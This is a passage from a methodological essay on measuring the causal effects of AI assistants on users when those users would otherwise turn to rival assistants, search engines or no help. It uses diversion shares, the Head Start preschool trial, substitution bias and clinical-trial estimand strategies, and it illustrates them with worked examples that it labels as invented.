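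Each reason implies a different next-best alternative. If the participant who polishes her essays in Claude lost it, she might polish them with ChatGPT or on her own. If someone lost the assistant they use for checking, they might stop checking. One participant, a wildlife photographer, stayed with Gemini for his hobby because it already had context about his obsession with birds, and he did not want to spend a day giving Claude the same context. He used Claude for other things, but it might not be his next-best alternative for talking about birds.

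Pyo and colleagues found that a person's next-best alternative can differ from task to task. They chose people who already used at least two models, so the study cannot show how common this is.

### What happened when new products arrived

New assistants enter the market every few months, so researchers can observe what people do when one is added. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. The data were daily counts of the tokens, or small chunks of text, that each model processed from January 11 to April 11, 2025.

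When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as the new model's use rose. Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of competing models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash the same month, and none of the comparison models lost use as Flash grew. He also saw no obvious losses after Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in March. He concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced an older model in the same family, while the two Gemini releases expanded the market.

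The Claude result supports the idea that a model's next-best alternative is often another model from the same developer. The evidence for market expansion is weaker. Total use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the study, and a rival can lose customers and still grow in a market expanding that fast. Some of the "new" use could also have come from developers who had used other models outside OpenRouter. Fradkin lists this among his assumptions and notes that the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro he studied was free and had usage limits.

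OpenRouter is also an unusual market because its traffic comes disproportionately from programming tools and apps for chatting with invented characters, and excludes use of ChatGPT's own app. Fradkin found that popular apps on OpenRouter use a mix of models, which he calls multi-homing. But an app can use several models even if each of its users sticks to one.

Cohen and colleagues studied ordinary consumers with worldwide data from phone app stores, comparing the 30 days before and after 15 launches by six of the companies. Total daily users rose around every launch, by 13.7% on average, and rivals often gained users too. For example, ChatGPT grew when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude grew when OpenAI released o3.

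This growth was faster than the market's normal rate. The market roughly tripled in 31 months, which works out to about 3.6% a month. But the launches may not have caused the extra growth. Some came so close together that their 30-day windows overlap, so the same new users could count towards two launches. The market grew by 19.1% around the release of o3 in April 2025, but some of that growth probably came from the popular image generator OpenAI released in late March, when ChatGPT gained users at a record pace. Cohen and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and could not establish causation.

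A new assistant can divert users from a rival that is still growing. If ChatGPT grew by 4% in the month Claude launched but would have grown by 6% without the launch, the launch diverted users from ChatGPT. Detecting that loss requires an estimate of how much ChatGPT would have grown without the launch.

Apptopia followed individual people instead of totals, measuring how long they spent in their existing chatbot app in the 30 days before and after downloading another. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT afterward. In the other three pairs it examined (Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT, and Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT or Claude), people spent more time in the app they already had.

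Downloading a second assistant is unlikely to have caused the increases in use of the first, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Some people probably download another app when they start a project that calls for more AI, and so use both. Others download one because they are already dissatisfied with the first. In both cases they chose when to download, and Apptopia reports no comparison with similar people who did not download anything.

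Apptopia also measured average time per daily user, which leaves out the days when someone did not open the app. A person who cut back from using ChatGPT every day to once a week, for the same 25 minutes each time, would show no decline. The 13.5% could therefore understate how much ChatGPT use people gave up. It could also overstate the effect of downloading Claude if these people were already losing interest in ChatGPT.

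### Why an arrival does not show what a removal would do

Suppose A has 100 users when B launches, and 10 of them leave for B. Those 10 prefer B to A, and the other 90 prefer A. But we can't tell from this what the 90 would use if A were unavailable. The share of them who would switch to B (the diversion share) could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

B's launch is more informative about what users would do if B were removed. If most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's early users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, many would presumably have gone back to it if Anthropic had withdrawn the new model a week later. The inference gets weaker with time. Someone whose first assistant was Gemini used to manage without one, but after a year of asking it for recipes and help with emails, they may no longer want to. If Gemini disappeared, they might switch to ChatGPT, even though they weren't using ChatGPT before they joined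 Gemini.

When a launch expands the market, growth in first-time users suggests that they would otherwise have used a search engine or no tool at all when they started. It does not show that they would go back to that if the assistant became unavailable now, so a regulator could draw the wrong conclusion from such launches.

Usage records also miss most non-digital alternatives. An app tracker can show that someone opened Gemini after closing ChatGPT, but not that they asked a colleague, looked in a textbook or gave up. In an Ipsos survey, 15% of employed people who used AI said they had started new tasks at work that they would not have done without it. Without any AI, these workers would probably not do those tasks. If only one assistant were unavailable, many of them would presumably use another.

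Search engines are easier to track, and their uses clearly overlap with those of assistants. In a survey for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information, a category that the survey described partly as a replacement for Google. That makes search a plausible alternative for many of their questions, though it doesn't show that they had stopped using search engines. Switching to Google would often mean switching to another AI product, because AI Overviews appeared in 39.4% of Google desktop searches in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025, according to Comscore.

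Market data rarely distinguish between tasks either. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 38% of employed US adults used chatbots for tasks at work, 13% of all adults used them to get news, and one in ten used them for emotional support. If ChatGPT disappeared, the same woman might write her reports with Copilot, read the news on a website and talk to her sister about her divorce. A study of loneliness needs the diversion shares for emotional support, but shares calculated from all her prompts would mostly reflect what she would use to write reports.

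### Asking people for their second choice

Researchers can ask users directly what they would do without A. When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviews mergers between shops, it asks customers where they would go if the shop closed. Conlon and Mortimer explain that it would ideally ask who would leave after a price rise, but too few customers would leave to give a reliable estimate. Asking about closure is a compromise for mergers, because people who would leave after a small price rise may differ from customers in general, but it is the right question for the removal of an assistant.

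A useful survey would ask about a particular task, since a person's answer may depend on the task. It could ask what the respondent last used A for, then what they would have done if A had shut down permanently. The options should include using each major rival, using a search engine, asking a particular person, doing the task alone and not doing it at all. To estimate diversion shares for use, meaning the share of A's use that would go to each option, researchers would then have to give more weight to people who use A more.

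Awan and colleagues asked respondents whether a 25% price increase would lead them to keep their plan, downgrade, switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools. The answers distinguish switching to a competitor from giving up AI tools, but they don't identify the competitor. They also measure the response to a higher price, which will differ from the response to a removal if the people who leave in each case are different.

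The main weakness of second-choice surveys is that people may not know their second choice. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Mortimer, 2022) used a survey covering 53,328 new-car purchases, which recorded the buyers' second choices. Unlike most chatbot users, car buyers have usually spent weeks comparing their options. If 86% of chatbot users regularly open only one app, many would be guessing about rivals they barely know, and they may name the most famous one.

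Survey respondents may also give answers that flatter them. A student who hands in essays written largely by A might claim that she would have written them herself, when she would actually have used B. Surveys would then overstate diversion to unaided work. If A and B were equally bad for writing skills, the next-best effect calculated from her answer would make A look more harmful than it is.

When a request is small, people may overstate how likely they were to use an alternative. Someone who asks A an idle question at a bus stop may tell a researcher that he would otherwise have searched for the answer, because being asked about alternatives prompts him to think of one. Without A, he might not have looked for an answer at all.

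Observing a real removal avoids both problems. Mortimer also describes an experiment with 66 snack machines in Chicago office buildings, in which researchers removed six products, including Snickers and Doritos, for about three weeks each. They could see what people bought instead without having to ask. An outage or a ban could provide a similar test for assistants. Comparing users' actual choices with their earlier predictions would show how far to trust the surveys.

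## How the mix of alternatives sets the size of the effect

Diversion shares describe where A's users would go, but not how much better or worse they would do there. The link between the two is easiest to see with one user and one rival. For any user,

Y(A) − Y(none) = [Y(A) − Y(B)] + [Y(B) − Y(none)].

The equation is always true because Y(B) is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. A's effect compared with no digital help equals its effect compared with B plus B's effect compared with no digital help. In the invented example, average scores on the unaided writing test were 60 with A, 61 with B and 70 with no digital help. A's effect compared with no digital help is therefore −10, the sum of −1 (A compared with B) and −9 (B compared with no digital help).

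A comparison with B leaves out those 9 points because A's users would lose them with B too. If A and B had the same score, the competitor-relative effect would be zero even if both made their users lose 30 points.

The equation only works if all three differences refer to the same people, test and period. Suppose one trial compares A with B among office workers for a month, and another compares B with no digital help among students for a year. Adding the two results would give a number that describes neither group.

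### Averaging over users' own alternatives

Some of A's users would move to B, but others would go back to a search engine or work alone. For a user whose next-best alternative is k, the effect of having A available is Y(A) − Y(k). Researchers can sort A's users by their next-best alternative, average the effect within each group, and then average across the groups, weighting each by its size. The result is

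E[Y(A) − Y(N)] = Σ w(k) × E[Y(A) − Y(k) | N = k].

Here w(k) is the diversion share to alternative k, Σ sums over all alternatives, and the vertical bar restricts the average to users whose next-best alternative is k. The derivation assumes only that each user has exactly one next-best alternative.

Suppose that the score differences in the invented example are the same in every group of users. Suppose also that B was little known when A launched, so most of A's early users would otherwise have used a search engine, but that a few years later most of A's users would otherwise use B.

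| Next-best alternative | A's score minus this score | Early share | Early contribution | Later share | Later contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival assistant B | −1 | 10% | −0.1 | 60% | −0.6 |
| Search engine | −8 | 70% | −5.6 | 25% | −2.0 |
| No digital help | −10 | 20% | −2.0 | 15% | −1.5 |
| **Next-best effect** | | | **−7.7** | | **−4.1** |

The next-best effect shrank from minus 7.7 to minus 4.1 although A did not change. Its users score 60 on the test in both periods, and would score 70 if they worked alone. Withdrawing A would once have raised their average score by 7.7 points but would now raise it by only 4.1, because most of them would move to an assistant that is nearly as bad for their writing.

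The remaining 5.9 points of the gap with no digital help are the average effect of the alternatives. Users who would move to B would lose 9 points compared with working alone, and users who would move to a search engine would lose 2. Weighted by the later shares, these losses contribute 5.4 and 0.5 points.

A developer could therefore publish a next-best effect every year, see it move towards zero, and credit its safety team. The figure could even improve while the product got worse. If an update lowered A's score from 60 to 58 between the two periods, every difference in the table would be 2 points worse in the later period. The next-best effect would then be minus 6.1, which still looks better than the original minus 7.7. Anyone comparing next-best effects over time needs the diversion shares and the separate differences as well as the total.

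Errors in the estimated shares cause errors in the estimated effect. Suppose 10% of A's users say in a survey that they would work alone when they would really use B. The estimated shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, and the next-best effect is estimated at minus 5.0 instead of minus 4.1. An error of ten percentage points seems quite possible, given how much existing surveys differ even on which assistants people use now.

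The differences are also unlikely to be the same in every group. People who would work alone if they lost A may have been getting the most practice before it arrived, so they may have more to lose. If A lowered their scores by 20 points instead of 10, their 15% share would contribute minus 3.0 instead of minus 1.5, and the next-best effect would be minus 5.6. To use the formula correctly, researchers need to compare A with a search engine among people who would use one instead, and with no digital help among people who would go without.

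### How the sign can change

Now suppose A's score is 63 instead of 60 and the other scores stay the same. A's users then do 2 points better than they would with B, but 5 points worse than with a search engine and 7 points worse than with no digital help.

With the later shares, the next-best effect is minus 1.1. Three in five users benefit slightly from having A instead of B, but the larger losses among the others outweigh this. The average would become positive if more than about 74% of A's users would move to B, with the rest split between search and no help in the same proportions as before. Withdrawing A would then lower its users' average score, even though all of them would write better if they had never used an assistant.

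Both findings can guide a decision. A regulator that can act only against A and cares only about writing skill should leave A on the market in that case. A school that can keep all assistants out of the classroom should not conclude that A is good for writing.

### Substitution in job training

Economists faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. In *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000) studied data from a randomized evaluation of a classroom training programme. A lottery determined who could enter the programme, but some people who lost took similar courses elsewhere, and some who won dropped out to pursue better alternatives. Both happened often enough to affect the results.

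Suppose that a training course raises yearly earnings by $1,000 for everyone who takes it, and that courses elsewhere are just as good. If 60% of the programme group and 40% of the control group take a course, training raises average earnings by $600 in the first group and $400 in the second. The trial finds a difference of only $200, and readers could wrongly conclude that training does little for the people who take it.

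Economists call this substitution bias. Heckman and colleagues warned that when an experiment finds a programme does no better than close substitutes, people often mistake this for evidence that the type of service they all provide is ineffective. The warning also applies to harm. If people who use A end up no lonelier than people who use B, both assistants may be harmless, or both may increase loneliness equally.

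Correcting the estimate requires knowing how good the substitutes are. In the example, 20 percentage points more of the programme group took a course, and dividing $200 by 20% gives the correct $1,000, but only because all the courses were equally good. If the courses elsewhere raised earnings by $500 instead, the difference in the trial would be $400, and the same division would give $2,000, twice the true effect of the programme's course.

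Substitution is a bias only when the aim is to measure the effect of training compared with no training. A government considering closing the programme needs the next-best effect, which includes substitution.

### Head Start and other preschools

The best-worked example is the Head Start trial. Kline and Walters analysed 3,571 children who had applied at age three or four, using the average of a vocabulary test and a test of early academic skills. The lottery changed where the children went in the first year as follows:

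| | Head Start | Another preschool | No preschool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a place | 82.2% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Not offered a place | 13.6% | 31.5% | 55.0% |
| Difference in percentage points | +68.6 | −23.2 | −45.5 |

The offer moved about 69% of children into Head Start. Of those, 34% (23.2 ÷ 68.6) would otherwise have gone to another preschool, and 66% would have stayed at home with a parent or other carer. These are diversion shares, calculated from the control group's observed choices, not a survey.

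For the children whom the offer moved, the next-best effect in the first year was a gain of 0.247 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.31. Kline and Walters split it up in the same way as the formula for A:

next-best effect = S × (effect compared with another preschool) + (1 − S) × (effect compared with home care).

S is the 34% who would have gone to another preschool. The first effect averages over those children only, and the second over the children who would have stayed at home.

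The lottery results are enough to estimate the total and S but not the two separate effects, since many pairs of effects would give the same total. If Head Start were exactly as good as the other preschools, the first effect would be zero and the second about 0.37. If the other preschools did nothing for test scores, both effects could be 0.247. To tell these cases apart, Kline and Walters used differences in how much the offer changed families' choices, which depended on such things as the child's first language and whether the centre provided transport. They combined these differences with a statistical model of how families choose, which assumes that the unobserved reasons for choosing a preschool are related to test scores in the same way across all these groups.

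In their 2016 results, Kline and Walters estimated that Head Start raised scores by 0.370 standard deviations compared with home care and lowered them by 0.093 compared with other preschools. The weighted average of these effects is 0.21, a little below the 0.247 estimated directly from the lottery. The first effect is fairly well established, with a standard error of 0.088. The second has a standard error of 0.154, so Head Start might be somewhat better than other preschools or considerably worse. In the 2015 working paper, their preferred estimate of the second effect was slightly positive, at 0.071. They also reported that another team, using a different statistical method and only the vocabulary test, found a gain of 0.21 compared with home care and a negligible effect compared with other preschools.

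So the trial's modest average effect seems to combine a large effect on some children with almost none on others. Many scholars and policymakers had taken the trial's results as evidence that Head Start was ineffective. Earlier studies that compared siblings had found larger gains. Kline and Walters suggest that those studies mostly measured Head Start against home care, when poor families had fewer other preschools to choose from. They also allow that the programme may have changed, or that the sibling comparisons may have been biased.

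The trial also disappointed people because its gains shrank over time, and the mix of alternatives in the first year would not by itself explain that. The estimated gain for children who attended because of the offer fell to 0.09 in the second year and 0.04 in the third. Kline and Walters note that these later estimates are imprecise, so the gains may not have disappeared completely.

### How much the mix matters within the trial

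Kline and Walters compared subgroups of children in the trial who had different mixes of alternatives. They found that the effect of Head Start was about 0.03 standard deviations smaller for each additional ten percentage points of children who would otherwise have gone to another preschool.

They also divided children into fifths according to the effect that the model predicted for them. The predicted effect was 0.03 in the lowest fifth and 0.47 in the highest, a gap of 0.44. When they assumed the same mix of alternatives for both fifths, the predictions were 0.13 and 0.35, and the gap was 0.22. So about half of the apparent difference in how much children benefited came from differences in what they would have done without Head Start. These are model estimates with wide margins of error, so "about half" is only a rough figure. But anyone who finds that assistant A harms teenagers more than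 adults should check whether the two groups would turn to different alternatives without it.

The mix also changed quickly as the children got older. Among three-year-olds whom the offer moved in the first year, 28% would otherwise have gone to another preschool. A year later, the figure for the same cohort was 72%, probably in large part because many state preschools accept only four-year-olds. Applying the two 2016 estimates to these shares would give an effect of 0.24 with the first mix and 0.04 with the second.

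The actual second-year estimate for this cohort was 0.245. This differs from the formula's prediction, but the comparison isn't a fair test because second-year test scores also reflect where the children spent the first year, when most of those moved by the offer would have been at home. The same problem would arise with skills that people build up or lose over a long period. Someone who would use B today might have spent the previous year working alone, so today's diversion shares cannot fully describe what people would otherwise have done over that period.

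### Why substitution belongs in the estimate

Kline and Walters argue that substitution is a feature of the policy environment, not a flaw in the trial, because extra places in Head Start would also draw some children from other preschools. They add that experiments that artificially block substitutes may give results that do not represent any real policy change.

To decide whether to offer more Head Start places, the government needs to know how many children would come from other preschools, but not the separate effects compared with home care and with other preschools. Children who switch from other preschools make the educational benefit look smaller, but they also lower the programme's net cost, because the government often pays for their old places too. Kline and Walters put the cost of a year of Head Start at $8,000 per child. When they ignored the savings from those old places, each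 dollar of net public spending gave the children $1.10 in extra lifetime earnings after tax. When they assumed that a place in another preschool cost the public $6,000, the figure rose to $1.84.

Among other conditions, the argument requires that any family that changes its plans because of an offer does so to attend Head Start, not to move from home care to another preschool. Otherwise, the difference between the two lottery groups would partly reflect moves that had nothing to do with attending Head Start. This condition is plausible for a preschool place. It is less certain in studies that offer access to assistants, because a free subscription to A could teach people what AI can do and lead some of them to try B.

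Rivals must also have free places, or the gains of the children who fill the vacated ones count as well. Kline and Walters write the total effect per child moved as

next-best effect + S × (effect of another preschool compared with home care, for the child who takes the free place).

They estimated this last effect at 0.330, which would raise the total from 0.247 to about 0.36. Withdrawing an assistant has the opposite problem. Its users would need capacity at a rival, and a rival short of computing power might slow down or lower the limits for its existing users.

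The people in the trial must also have alternatives similar to those of the people the policy would affect. The Head Start trial drew on a national sample of applicants, so its mix of alternatives is a reasonable guide to offering more places to similar families. It is a poorer guide to a policy, such as a free bus, that would attract other families. Kline and Walters found that, among children who would otherwise have been cared for at home, those whose families were less inclined to choose Head Start gained more from attending it. In their simulations, making the programme more attractive also increased the share of new children who would otherwise have attended other preschools, which partly offset these larger gains.

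Finally, the alternatives have to stay roughly as they were. If nearly every child without a place in Head Start went to an equally good preschool, Head Start's next-best effect on test scores would be close to zero, and Kline and Walters point out that the choice between the two would then depend only on cost. A government that knows only the total effect cannot calculate how it will change when the mix of alternatives changes, so it needs the separate effects. A changing mix is likely to be the usual situation for assistants, whose rivals have multiplied within a few years.

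### Why subtraction does not give the rival's effect

Head Start raises scores by 0.344 compared with home care and by 0.071 compared with other preschools, but these two effects are for different children. Their difference, 0.273, is therefore not necessarily the effect of other preschools compared with home care. The identity at the start of this section allows that subtraction only when both effects are for the same set of people.

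In the 2015 working paper, Kline and Walters estimated how both groups of children would have scored in all three settings:

| Without Head Start, the child would | Score in Head Start | Score in another preschool | Score at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay at home | 0.268 | 0.190 | −0.076 |
| go to another preschool | 0.200 | 0.129 | −0.591 |

The scores are in standard deviations from the control group's average. The 0.344 comes from the first row (0.268 minus −0.076), and the 0.071 comes from the second (0.200 minus 0.129).

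Comparing the entries within a single row gives the effect of the rival preschools. They would raise scores by 0.27 among the children who would stay at home, and by 0.72 among the children who would go to them. The subtraction happens to be about right for the first group, but it is less than half the correct size for the second. An official who used it to decide whether to close the other preschools would badly underestimate the damage, because the children who attend them are in the second row.

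The figure of minus 0.591 deserves little confidence because it comes entirely from the model. Children in the second row would attend some preschool whether or not they won the lottery, so the trial has no direct evidence of how they would score at home. Subtracting one average from another does not supply that evidence, which is part of the problem with subtraction.

Suppose researchers find that assistant A lowers writing scores by 10 points among people who would otherwise work alone, and by 1 point among people who would otherwise use assistant B. They cannot infer that B lowers its users' scores by 9 points. The people who would use B may be skilled professionals who would lose only 3 points with it, or students still learning to write who would lose 20. To measure B's effect, researchers would have to compare how people who would use B score with it and without any digital help.

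### Where the comparison with preschools breaks down

Kline and Walters could classify each child in the Head Start trial as being in Head Start, in another preschool or at home. Many people who use assistants don't fit into a single category. A user might draft with A and check the result with B, and if A disappeared she might do both with B. Because she already uses B, her next-best alternative would be to use it more, for drafting as well as checking.

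The formula can still apply if researchers redefine the options as whole patterns of use, such as "A for drafting and B for checking" or "B for everything". But the number of patterns grows very fast as tools are added. Five assistants and a search engine give 64 combinations, even before counting how much time people spend on each tool or what they use it for. Most combinations would have too few users for a reliable estimate, so researchers would have to group them, and the result would depend on the grouping.

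Assistants also change much faster than preschools. A child who started Head Start in the autumn took the test the following spring, after a few months in much the same programme. During a six-month study of A, the developers could release several new versions of both A and B. If an update halfway through made B worse for writing, Y(B) would be an average over two different products, and it would not describe the version of B available when the study ended.

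Suppose the update eventually lowered B's score from 61 to 58. With A back at 60 and the later diversion shares from the invented example, A's next-best effect would change from minus 4.1 to minus 2.3. The diversion shares would probably be changing too, given how far market shares moved in the first half of 2026. Any report of an assistant's next-best effect therefore needs to include a date and the product versions available then.

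## Defining exposure when one person uses several assistants

If a study sorts people into users and non-users of assistant A, someone who spends five hours a week with A and five with B counts as a user of A. So does someone who spends twenty hours a week with A and uses no other assistant. To define A's effect on either of them, researchers need to replace the label "user" with a record of how much each person uses each assistant, for which tasks, and in what order.

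### Recording amounts, tasks and order

The amount of use is the easiest part of exposure to define. If a is a person's weekly hours with A and b is their weekly hours with B, the potential outcome becomes Y(a, b). Y(5, 5) is the test score the person would have after six months of using each assistant for five hours a week, and Y(0, 5) is the score they would have if they used B for the same five hours but didn't use A.

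Counting hours also helps with the problem that patterns of use multiply as tools are added. Researchers can fit a formula to the combinations that many people use and apply it to the rare ones. The formula has to be right, though. Suppose the scores on the unaided writing test follow the invented rule

score = 70 − 1.0a − 0.9b.

Ten hours a week with A alone gives a score of 60 and ten hours with B alone gives 61, as in the earlier example. The rule assumes that the twentieth hour does as much damage as the first, which real data might not support.

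Hours of use also don't show how people use an assistant. Two students may each spend an hour with A on an essay, but one writes a draft and asks A to correct it, while the other has A write the draft and then edits it. The first student gets far more practice at writing. One participant in the diary study by Pyo and colleagues used ChatGPT for both emotional support and workplace reports, and a study of loneliness would need to count those two uses separately.

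Another participant took ChatGPT's answer to Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then asked ChatGPT whether the evidence was correct. Someone who got the original answer from Gemini and used ChatGPT only to check it might spend as many minutes with each assistant as this participant did. If the outcome is what people end up believing, the order in which they used the assistants could matter more than the time they spent with each.

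Researchers can't record everything, so they have to decide which distinctions are likely to affect their outcome. For writing skill, I expect who wrote the first draft to matter more than the exact number of minutes of use.

### One name, several versions

Even a complete record of hours is ambiguous if "an hour with A" can mean different things. Potential outcomes rely on the consistency assumption, which states that the result researchers observe for someone who had exposure d is that person's Y(d). This requires Y(d) to have a single value. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) extends the theory to treatments with several versions, such as an operation whose result depends on the surgeon.

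Versions matter only if they would give the person different outcomes, and they can matter for one outcome but not another. An update that makes A friendlier might change how lonely its users feel without affecting their writing.

One assistant can have several versions. A developer can update the model without changing the product's name, so six months of using A starting in January may differ from six months starting in July. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) cites earlier work by VanderWeele that treats different starting times as versions of a treatment. One product can also contain several models, and either software or the user chooses between them. A participant in Pyo and colleagues' study used Gemini's Thinking mode when he needed logical flow and its Fast mode to change a single word.

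One model can also reach people through several products. A programmer might use the same model in a chat app and in a code editor, where it has different instructions and no memory of the chats. Researchers studying the chat assistant would count only the hours in the chat app, but researchers studying the model would also count the hours in the code editor.

Researchers could treat every version as a separate treatment, but they often don't know which version each person got. VanderWeele and Hernan add that a patient who can't choose her surgeon may care most about the average result across surgeons. They show that the usual estimate can still be meaningful as the average effect when each person gets the version they would actually have received.

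That average depends on how people come to receive each version. Suppose A gives three quarters of its users a fast model that lowers their writing scores by 12 points, and gives the rest a slower model that lowers them by 4. A's average effect is minus 10 points. If the developer reverses the proportions, the effect becomes minus 6, although neither model has changed.

Outside a randomized trial, researchers may also have to adjust for anything that influences both whether people use A and which version they get. For example, an employer might influence both by buying the better model for its staff. These employees would be overrepresented among A's users, so the users' results would not reliably show how everyone else would do with the free model. VanderWeele and Hernan show that researchers don't need this adjustment to estimate the average effect on current users if the alternative has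 only one version. But "no assistant" often has several versions, since search engines may or may not show AI summaries.

Randomization removes these shared causes, but *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) warns that the treatment researchers randomly assign may not be exactly the one they intend to study. A trial that gives participants paid subscriptions to A estimates the effect of the paid version, which may differ from the effect of the free one.

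The label "user" also creates multiple versions of the exposure. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes this point about "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop within weeks and mothers who continue for months, with or without supplements. "Starting to use A" is just as broad. If A's users average five hours a week in one country and two in another, and B's hours are the same, A's effect under the invented rule is minus 5 in the first country and minus 2 in the second, even though an hour with A does the same damage in both.

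### Removing A when other use stays fixed or adjusts

For someone who uses assistants A and B, "without A" can mean that she uses B as before, or that she uses B more. Suppose she spends five hours a week with each. If A disappeared, she would move four of her hours with A to B and do the remaining hour's work without digital help.

| Situation | Hours with A | Hours with B | Score | A's effect |
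|---|---|---|---|---|
| A available | 5 | 5 | 60.5 | |
| A removed, B unchanged | 0 | 5 | 65.5 | −5.0 |
| A removed, four hours move to B | 0 | 9 | 61.9 | −1.4 |

The two effects differ by 3.6 points, the damage from four extra hours with B at 0.9 points each.

Statisticians call the minus 5.0 a controlled direct effect, which *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes as the result of changing one treatment while setting another to a chosen level. The minus 1.4 is a total effect, which *Nonparametric inference for interventional effects with multiple mediators* (2020) defines by letting the variables between treatment and outcome take the values they naturally would.

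A developer considering withdrawing A, or a regulator considering banning it, needs to know the next-best effect. For this user, whose next-best alternative to A is nine hours a week with B, that effect is minus 1.4.

The minus 5.0 is the right figure when B's hours will not rise. The user might need it to decide whether to do those five hours of writing by hand, and a school might need it if it can both block A and limit B. But *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) notes that fixing a variable for a whole population generally takes a structural measure, such as a seatbelt law or an age limit for alcohol. Banning A would not raise her score by 5 points unless something also kept B's hours from rising.

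The minus 5.0 is also the right figure for predicting the effect of redesigning A. If A no longer harmed her writing and she kept using both assistants as before, her score would rise by 5 points, not 1.4.

The effect may also depend on what reduces her hours. A price rise, a daily limit and a personal resolution could each cut her use of A by five hours but affect her writing differently. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) explains that an exposure has no single effect when different ways of changing it can have different effects.

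### A lesson from nutrition research

Nutrition researchers face a similar problem because people who eat less of one food usually eat more of another. *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research* distinguishes the effect of adding a nutrient to someone's diet from the effect of replacing other calories with it.

Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant (2022), in *Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects*, simulated diets with known effects on blood glucose. In the simulation, eating 100 kilocalories of meat instead of fish raised glucose by 0.16 mg/dL, but eating meat instead of an average mix of everything else lowered it by 0.78 mg/dL. The sign of the effect again depends on what the meat replaces.

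Tomova and colleagues suspect that many researchers estimate substitution effects by accident, because they adjust for total energy intake without realizing that this changes the question. The same could happen with assistants. If t is total hours with both, so that t = a + b, the invented rule becomes

score = 70 − 0.9t − 0.1a.

A researcher who adjusts for total AI use would therefore estimate the effect of spending an hour with A instead of B, which lowers scores by only 0.1 points. Adding an hour with A to a person's total use lowers them by a full point.

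Tomova and colleagues also found that estimates were typically more accurate when a single food replaced another than when several foods did. The hours users stop spending on A would probably go to several alternatives, which is the case where estimates were typically less accurate.

### When one assistant changes the effect of another

The invented rule also assumes that A does the same damage whether or not someone uses B. This may be wrong for people who check one assistant against another. In *LLMartini*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 19 people a website with four models for a week. The participants made 1,893 valid queries and received 8,058 outputs, about four per query, including repeated attempts. The website made comparison unusually easy, and the researchers required at least 70 requests from each person, so these figures don't measure ordinary behaviour.

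Suppose that a person writing reports makes the following number of errors per 100 factual claims:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 8 | 12 |
| With A | 10 | 4 |

A adds 2 errors if she doesn't use B but removes 8 if she does, because she can then compare two sets of answers. "A's effect with other use held fixed" is therefore incomplete here without the level at which B is fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) makes the general point that such an effect can depend on that level, particularly when the two treatments interact.

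Checking may not reduce errors this much. Four of Pyo and colleagues' participants checked answers across assistants, but the study did not measure their error rates. If A and B tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement could make a user more confident in a wrong answer.

### Effects that persist after a switch

A person's current use may not explain their current score. Suppose someone starts with a score of 70, loses 10 points while using A for six months, and then moves to B. Six months later, half of that loss remains, and B has lowered the score by another 9 points. The score is now 70 − 5 − 9 = 56, compared with 61 for someone who has only ever used B. If researchers recorded only current use, they would attribute all 14 lost points to B.

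Medical researchers call such a lasting influence carry-over. In trials where patients take one drug and then another, researchers often leave a gap, known as a washout, so the first drug can leave the body. A gap of a few weeks might not be long enough for a writing habit to fade, and a false belief could last until something corrects it.

Carry-over from ChatGPT may be especially common. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini as their main assistant came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had switched to Claude. The numbers are small and the respondents were mostly AI enthusiasts, but a study that compares Gemini's users with ChatGPT's could easily be comparing former ChatGPT users with current ones.

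First experiences can also shape how people use an assistant later. One participant in Pyo and colleagues' study found ChatGPT's early writing showy and Claude's calm and clear, and kept trusting Claude for writing.

If B can import the notes that A has stored about a user, B may answer that user differently than it would answer a newcomer. B with the imported notes is then another version of B. Importing notes also makes it easier to switch from A to B, so a study of A's removal should specify whether users can take their stored notes with them.

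### Switching after a study has started

The FDA guidance on estimands offers the treatment-policy and hypothetical strategies for people who switch treatments during a trial. The guidance comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), describes these and three other strategies for handling intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and affect the meaning or existence of later measurements.

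A hypothetical trial shows how much the choice of definition can matter. Researchers randomly assign 1,000 adults to use A for emotional support and another 1,000 to use no assistant. After three months they measure distress, with higher scores meaning more distress. In each group, 800 people would stay with A if assigned to it. Their scores average 28 if they are assigned to A and 30 if they are assigned to no assistant. The other 200 would find A upsetting and switch to B. Their scores average 50 if they are assigned to A and 40 if they are assigned to no assistant.

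| Strategy | What the researchers compare | A's effect on distress |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Everyone's final score, including those who moved to B | +0.4 |
| Hypothetical | Final scores if the 200 had kept using A | +1.6 |
| Composite | Share who left in distress or finished above a cut-off | +12 percentage points |
| While on treatment | Final scores, or the last score before leaving A | −0.6 |
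| Principal stratum | Final scores among people who would stay with A | −2.0 |

Under the treatment-policy strategy, moving to B counts as part of being offered A. The average is 32.4 in the A group and 32 in the control group. Researchers have to keep measuring people after they leave A. This is often possible because, as ICH notes, someone who stops a treatment has not necessarily withdrawn from the study. Applying the result elsewhere assumes that people there would leave A as often and go to similar alternatives.
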